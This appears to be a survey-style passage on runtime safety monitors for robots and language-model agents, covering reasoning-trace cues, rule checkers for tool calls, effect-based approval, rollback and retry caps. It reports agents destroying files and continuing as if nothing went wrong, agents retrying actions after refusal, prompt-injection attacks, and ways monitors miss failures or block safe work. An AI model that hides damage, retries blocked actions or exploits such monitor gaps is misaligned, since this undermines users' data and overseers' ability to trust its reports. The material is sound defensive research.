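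On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered within ten seconds understood the situation nearly as well as slower ones. The manoeuvres the models chose also kept the vessel further from fires than simple geometric rules did. One run on the water tested the whole sequence, from the alert to a human operator taking over. At 2 m/s, the vessel travels 20 m during a ten-second judgement, which may be acceptable in an open harbour but not beside a quay.

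The manoeuvre also has to allow for the time the operator needs to take control. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which this could take more than 20 seconds, even in simple situations. Draft international rules require that the operator can override the system at any time and that the system does not change the voyage plan without approval. The vessel therefore makes only a short manoeuvre, which limits its interference with the journey.

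### Choosing where to think

Sinha and colleagues' drone has to deliberate wherever an anomaly appears, but a robot that knows where the danger lies can choose a better place to deliberate. Budd and colleagues trained a meta-level for a simulated robot that crosses a radioactive area. The robot receives radiation while it plans as well as while it moves, so it should stop to plan only where the radiation is low.

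Suppose a robot needs four planning steps, each of which would expose it to 10 units of radiation where it stands but 1 unit in a sheltered spot further along its route. Waiting to plan until it reaches the shelter would reduce its exposure by 36 units. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, the robot may stop planning because the radiation is high, but the rule cannot account for this reduction because it treats the present as the last chance to plan.

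Budd and colleagues trained their meta-level on 10,000 simulated problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They measured how far each method's total exposure exceeded that of a perfect policy that needed no planning time. Lin and colleagues' method had 2.4 times as much excess exposure as Budd and colleagues' method, and a method that planned only at the start had 2.9 times as much. In one example, the robot planned for four steps at the start and then for longer once it reached a low-radiation area. It paused for one more planning step on the rest of its 80-step route.

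Waiting can also provide better information. In a second set of problems, an obstacle might block the shorter route to the finish, and the robot could find out only by reaching the spot. It learned to make a simple plan first and to work out the longer route only if it found the obstacle.

The meta-level can pause the robot in a sheltered spot on its route, but it cannot make the planner add a detour to one. It also assumes an accurate model of the environment, including the penalty for planning in each place, so it does not protect the robot from hazards the model leaves out. A robot could still apply the same idea before entering a narrow tunnel by checking any doubtful readings at the entrance, where it can still stop or turn back, and using only the fast detector and prepared fallbacks inside.

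### Unusual scenes and unsafe ones

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar a scene is, which is only indirect evidence of danger. Suppose a robot encounters 1,000 scenes, divided as follows.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 945 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 10 |

A detector that recognises unfamiliar scenes perfectly will flag all 50 unfamiliar scenes, although 40 of them are safe. It will also miss 5 of the 15 dangerous scenes because those 5 are familiar. A language model that classifies every flagged scene correctly can prevent the 40 needless interventions, but the detector never passes it the 5 scenes that were missed. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch those 5 only by also flagging scenes that the robot handles safely every day.

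The same mismatch occurs in robot arms. *EqC* (2026) notes that an adaptable robot may do well in an unfamiliar scene, while an ordinary task can fail because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors build up. It therefore counts an intervention as correct only if the task would otherwise have failed. *SAFE* (2025) similarly argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive, especially for general-purpose robots that often receive new tasks. Its detector learns from both successful and failed attempts, so it can detect failures that look familiar. However, engineers need examples of these failures, which are much easier to collect from a robot arm than from a passenger aircraft.

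Other designs add information to the anomaly score. *RAFAIL* (2026) combines the score for an unusual relationship between objects with an estimate of how much that relationship matters at the current stage of the task. A misplaced lid, for instance, might not matter until the robot has to close the jar. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that existing anomaly detectors tend to predict failure too early in an attempt. It also describes FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's policy is uncertain about its next actions. Requiring both conditions should reduce needless alarms, but FIPER will not raise an alarm if the policy makes a confident mistake in a familiar scene.

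The extra information takes time to compute. *ReAP* (2026) measured 9.7 milliseconds per check for its learned detector, while *Foresight* (2026), which uses a large model to predict the effects of the robot's actions, needed about 183 milliseconds. A robot moving at 5 m/s would travel about 5 cm and 0.9 m during these delays. Both measurements come from data-centre processors, so a robot's own computer would probably need longer.

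Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot could reduce repeated false alarms by remembering the anomalies that the language model judged harmless, so that the keyboard, for example, would not trigger a second query. But GPT-4 wrongly classified 11% of the dangerous anomalies in their air taxi scenarios as harmless. If the robot stored those scenes as safe, the fast detector would treat them as familiar and not query the language model again. Adding a scene only after a person had confirmed the judgement would be safer, but it would bring back some of the human supervision that the monitor was meant to replace.

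## Language model agents redirected before an unsafe action

Here the task process is a large language model that acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to run a command, edit a file or make a payment. The program returns the result as text, and the model writes its next call. Such an agent can often wait for a check that would take too long on a moving drone, because the files it works on will still be there ten seconds later. Working out what an action would do is harder than finding time for the check.

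Nobody has listed the states a language model agent can be in or the probabilities of moving between them, so a monitor has no formal model of the task to check against. The monitor may also learn little from the tool call itself about whether the action is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent runs the project's "clean" routine. The same command deletes only files that the compiler can regenerate in one workspace, but deletes the source code and the project's history in another.

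Stopping can be harmful too. If an agent halts after removing a database's old tables but before creating the new ones, the user has neither. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, are also irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) uses a definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Deleting a file is therefore reversible if the file has a backup.

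Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This suggests that a monitor should not rely on the agent's own account, although the percentages do not describe everyday use because people are more likely to report disasters than minor slips.

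### Making candidate actions visible

Many language models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they act. A monitor that checks only the final action misses the alternatives in the trace, but reading the whole trace means finding a few decisions among thousands of words.

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to produce behaviour cues, which are special sequences of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), immediately before particular behaviours. The answer cue comes before the answer or action the model would choose if it had to stop at that point. The continue cue comes before further reasoning, and the stop cue before the end of the reasoning. A monitor can find the cues with a simple text search and can steer the model by inserting a continue or stop cue itself.

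The researchers made the training examples as follows:

1. They cut off an ordinary reasoning trace after each paragraph.
2. At each cut, they added a sentence saying that time had run out, and recorded the model's answer.
3. They inserted these answers and the cues into the original trace, leaving out any answer that repeated the previous one.
4. They trained the model on the edited traces.

Neither prompting alone nor reinforcement learning worked, because the models stuck to the first answer they wrote. In a later test, the researchers gave an untrained model 100 traces, each containing one answer and reasoning towards a different one. The model repeated the answer given in the trace 73% of the time.

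The two trained models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, are fairly small, and neither became worse at its tasks after training. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen's score rose from 62.5% to 69.2%. How well the models followed inserted cues varied by task. In a grid world with hazards, Qwen stopped after every stop cue and kept reasoning after 97% of continue cues. On AIME problems it kept reasoning after only 31% of continue cues, and in a cooking game it stopped after only 55% of stop cues.

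### Recovering a safe action from the reasoning

The grid world, called Hazardworld, tests whether a monitor can use the cues to prevent unsafe actions. The agent has to collect a ball, a box and a key on a grid containing lava, water and grass. It sees only nearby squares. It receives a written constraint, such as "Avoid Water", and fails if it breaks the constraint too often.

Cui and colleagues built a rule-based monitor from the outcomes of actions in training runs. It checks each candidate action that follows an answer cue in the agent's reasoning and records the latest safe one. If the reasoning ends with an unsafe action, the monitor sends the recorded action instead. Suppose the agent considers moving up, then right, both of which are safe, and finally decides to move down into water. The monitor sends "right". If it has recorded no safe action, the agent does nothing for that step.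 Unlike a Simplex switch, which hands control to a separate controller, this monitor uses an action that the agent itself proposed.

More than 80% of the traces that ended with an unsafe action contained a safe candidate that the monitor could recover. The table gives the overall results for Qwen3-8B. Average reward does not account for violations, while adjusted reward counts an episode as zero if the agent exceeded its allowance.

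| Configuration | Success | Adjusted reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46% | 2.35 | 4.86 |
| Model with cues | 46% | 2.45 | 4.64 |
| Model with cues and rule-based monitor | 96% | 3.99 | 3.99 |

The monitor more than doubled the success rate but reduced the average reward by 14%, from 4.64 to 3.99, which is a measure of its interference. Without the monitor, the agent could earn reward even in episodes where it broke the constraint too often. The recovered action may also suit the task poorly, because the monitor selects it for being safe and recent, and the model had later switched to a different action.

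The table lacks a comparison with a monitor that uses the same rules but makes the agent skip its turn or reason again. That monitor would block the same unsafe actions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the recovered actions. Recovering actions does save computation. If 100 traces of 4,000 tokens each ended unsafely, replacing them all would take about 400,000 tokens, and some of the new traces might end unsafely too. Recovering an action from 80 of the original traces would reduce this to about 80,000 tokens. The Hazardworld results come from a single run over a fixed set of layouts.

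Cui and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, to judge whether a stretch of the agent's reasoning was leading to a safe or an unsafe action. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier raises few false alarms and misses few cases. Across ten checkpoints during training, the score ranged from 12% to 66% with cues and from 22% to 49% without them. Training hardly helped the version with cues, which scored 58% before training and 60% at the end. An F1 score of 60% could mean that the monitor misses 40% of unsafe actions and that 40% of its alarms are false. The researchers concluded that neither version was reliable enough to use.

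The rule-based monitor scored 99.54%. Hazardworld suits rules unusually well because it has only a few moves and types of square, and moving onto water always has the same effect. But a shell command, which a coding agent uses to run programs and change files, can have almost any effect.

### Rules for tool calls

Engineers can still write rules for particular dangers. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger might be a bank transfer, the condition that the recipient is not a family member, and the response to ask the user. The other possible responses are to stop, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider its plan. Checking the conditions takes a few milliseconds.

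Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot. The robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

They also gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, with 58 programs in total, the agent's code did not contain the risk being tested. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one interruption in six was needless. The agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the test never triggered the rule against such deletions. Wang and colleagues do not name the language models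 behind the two agents.

Writing rules takes effort, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write some. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in new examples. One of its rules for the household robot banned pouring altogether, which would have prevented the robot from watering a plant.

Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a shop's agent may exchange an item only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange, and text claiming that the customer agreed is not enough. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) check every tool call against the shop's database and a log of earlier events. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the checker follows the rules' formal meaning. The guarantee holds only if the rules are right, the records are accurate and every call passes through the checker. *What Can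 Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on such systems, similarly uses "certified" only for guarantees that depend on fixed checks or explicit statistical assumptions.

The table shows LeanGuard's results on simulated customer-service tasks, combined over five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

| | No rules | Plain refusal | Refusal with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed data | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
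| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Giving a reason for each refusal recovered about half of the lost task success, although the difference from refusing without a reason could be due to chance. Most of the blocked calls would probably have done no damage, since only about 33 forbidden calls changed any data when there were no rules.

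LeanGuard can also look for a permitted call close to the refused one, much as a minimal-change filter looks for the nearest safe command. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, LeanGuard found a permitted alternative for 88, usually in about 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives changed a refund so that the money went back to the original payment method. The agents did not receive the alternatives during the tests, so their effect on task success is unknown. *AgentTrust* (2026) also suggests safer alternatives when it blocks a call. In *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), the monitor can allow a plan, block it, ask the user or send the plan back for revision.

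A second test of LeanGuard included instructions planted by attackers, and LeanGuard's rules let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

A rule can also help the task when the forbidden action would ruin the result. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied simulated airline bookings, where 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures left wrong data in the database without any error message. Adding four simple checks before each change raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Nearly all of gpt-4o-mini's improvement came from a check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked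 a call, while another check was right only 5% of the time.

An agent may still fail to finish a task safely after its unsafe actions are blocked. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports one set of tests in which up to 94% of unsafe actions were intercepted, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

### One deletion under four responses

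Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old exports permanently. There is a 5% chance that the folder contains something the user needs and has nowhere else. The monitor could respond in four ways:

- It could block the deletion.
- It could ask the user.
- It could substitute a reversible action, such as moving the folder to a trash folder.
- It could let the agent delete the folder in a copy of the workspace, check what has gone, and roll back if necessary.

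The following numbers are illustrative, with losses and effort both measured in minutes of the user's time. Losing needed files counts as 1,000 minutes. Whenever the monitor or the user keeps or restores the folder, the user spends 15 minutes sorting it by hand. A question that shows only the command takes one minute and catches half of the wrong deletions, while one that lists the files takes two minutes and catches 95%. Emptying the trash later takes one minute, and the user notices 90% of mistakes before then. The check in the copy takes none of the user's time, catches 90% of wrong deletions, and mistakenly rolls back 1% of right ones.

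| Response | Cost if the deletion is right | Cost if it is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without a check | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Block | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask, showing the command | 1 | 508.5 | 26.4 |
| Ask, listing the files | 2 | 66.3 | 5.2 |
| Move to the trash | 1 | 114.5 | 6.7 |
| Check in a copy, then keep or roll back | 0.15 | 113.5 | 5.8 |

The second column measures interference and the third mostly measures safety. Blocking is the safest response but interferes the most. Asking the user is worthwhile only if the user can see what the action will do. Many real permission prompts show a command without its effects, and Zhong and colleagues found that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests.

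With these numbers, the monitor should check the deletion in a copy when the probability of a wrong deletion is below about 4%, show the user a list of files and ask between 4% and 20%, and block the deletion above 20%. It could also check the deletion in a copy and then move the folder to the trash if the check finds nothing wrong. If the two safeguards miss different mistakes, this reduces the expected time lost to about 2.3 minutes when the probability of a wrong deletion is 5%. But moving the folder to the trash does not free disk space until someone empties the trash.

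### Judging what a command did

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that checks a command's effects before keeping them. Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files the command read, changed or deleted. A second language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

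Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version was always a mistake. The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, and Caper's approver ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

| Method | Harmful outcomes | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
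|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Rules, with a model for unclear cases (CARE) | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's own classifier | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Agent reviews and undoes its own changes (YoloFS) | 35.3% | 22.5% | Not applicable |
| Caper's approver without the report of effects | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The report showed the approver whether a source file had disappeared. Without it, the approver had to predict what a tool would do, and it blocked most of the safe twins. A language model can therefore be a useful monitor when it has good evidence, but the choice of model matters. When a weaker approver received the same report, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks had a harmful outcome.

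On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or paused to ask the user. Approval typically took 3.2 seconds per command.

Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS holds all of the agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent sees the effects of each command and can undo them. In the designers' own tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs.

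A simpler rollback system doesn't have to assess a command's effects, but it misses many mistakes. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before an uncertain command and restores it only if the command returns an error. Deleting the wrong folder usually produces no error, so the system would not undo it.

### Effects that a rollback cannot reach

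Restoring a snapshot does not reverse a payment or unsend an email, and it can cause a second payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money just before a crash. The system restores a snapshot from before the transfer, and the agent writes a new request with a different reference number, which the bank accepts as a separate transfer. To prevent this, the system needs a record of outside effects that survives the rollback, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also points out. LeanGuard records each approved call before running it and does not automatically retry a call whose outcome is unknown.

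For some outside actions, the agent can take a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. POLAR describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares these actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but cannot get a visa appointment, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The user may still pay cancellation fees, and a compensating action can itself fail.

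Rollback can be incomplete even on one computer. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that undoing only file changes leaves running programs inconsistent with the files. A program might still hold data from a file that no longer exists. The agent's conversation also has to match the restored workspace, or the agent may assume it has finished work that the rollback removed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the conversation and the workspace but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so the agent can try something different.

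### Limiting recovery attempts

An agent may keep trying an action after it is refused. When refused without a reason, one model in LeanGuard's tests (Qwen3.5-2B) made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. Giving a reason reduced this to 1.4.

Another option is to cap the number of attempts, as SolveBind does for agents that operate graphical interfaces. In *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe how SolveBind places a supervisor between the language model and the interface. Before sending an action, the supervisor checks it against the evidence gathered so far and the remaining recovery attempts. The researchers tested SolveBind with nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly on websites' human-verification checks. The tests counted a completed task as a success, so they provide little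 evidence about safety.

Removing the cap raised success from 82.22% to 83.56%, or from 185 to 188 of 225 runs. The runs took 3.7 times as long on average and used 2.4 times as many tokens. Each of the three extra successes took as much additional time as about 200 capped runs. A difference of three runs could easily be chance, but the increases in time and tokens are much larger.

Song and colleagues based the cap on the principle behind Russell and Wefald's work, that a computation should be worth more than the resources it uses. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 units and each recovery attempt uses resources worth 8. If the chance of success is 40% on the first attempt and halves with each failure, successive attempts have expected values of 40, 20, 10 and 5 units, so the agent should stop after three. A fixed cap only approximates this rule, and it will be too low for some tasks and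 too high for others.

SolveBind offers no formal guarantee that the supervisor's decisions are correct or that the agent will not get stuck. A cap also does not determine the state the agent leaves behind when it gives up. After a failed file operation, the system could restore the last snapshot and report what it tried. After a payment with an unknown outcome, it should leave the record in place and ask a person to check with the bank before anyone tries again.
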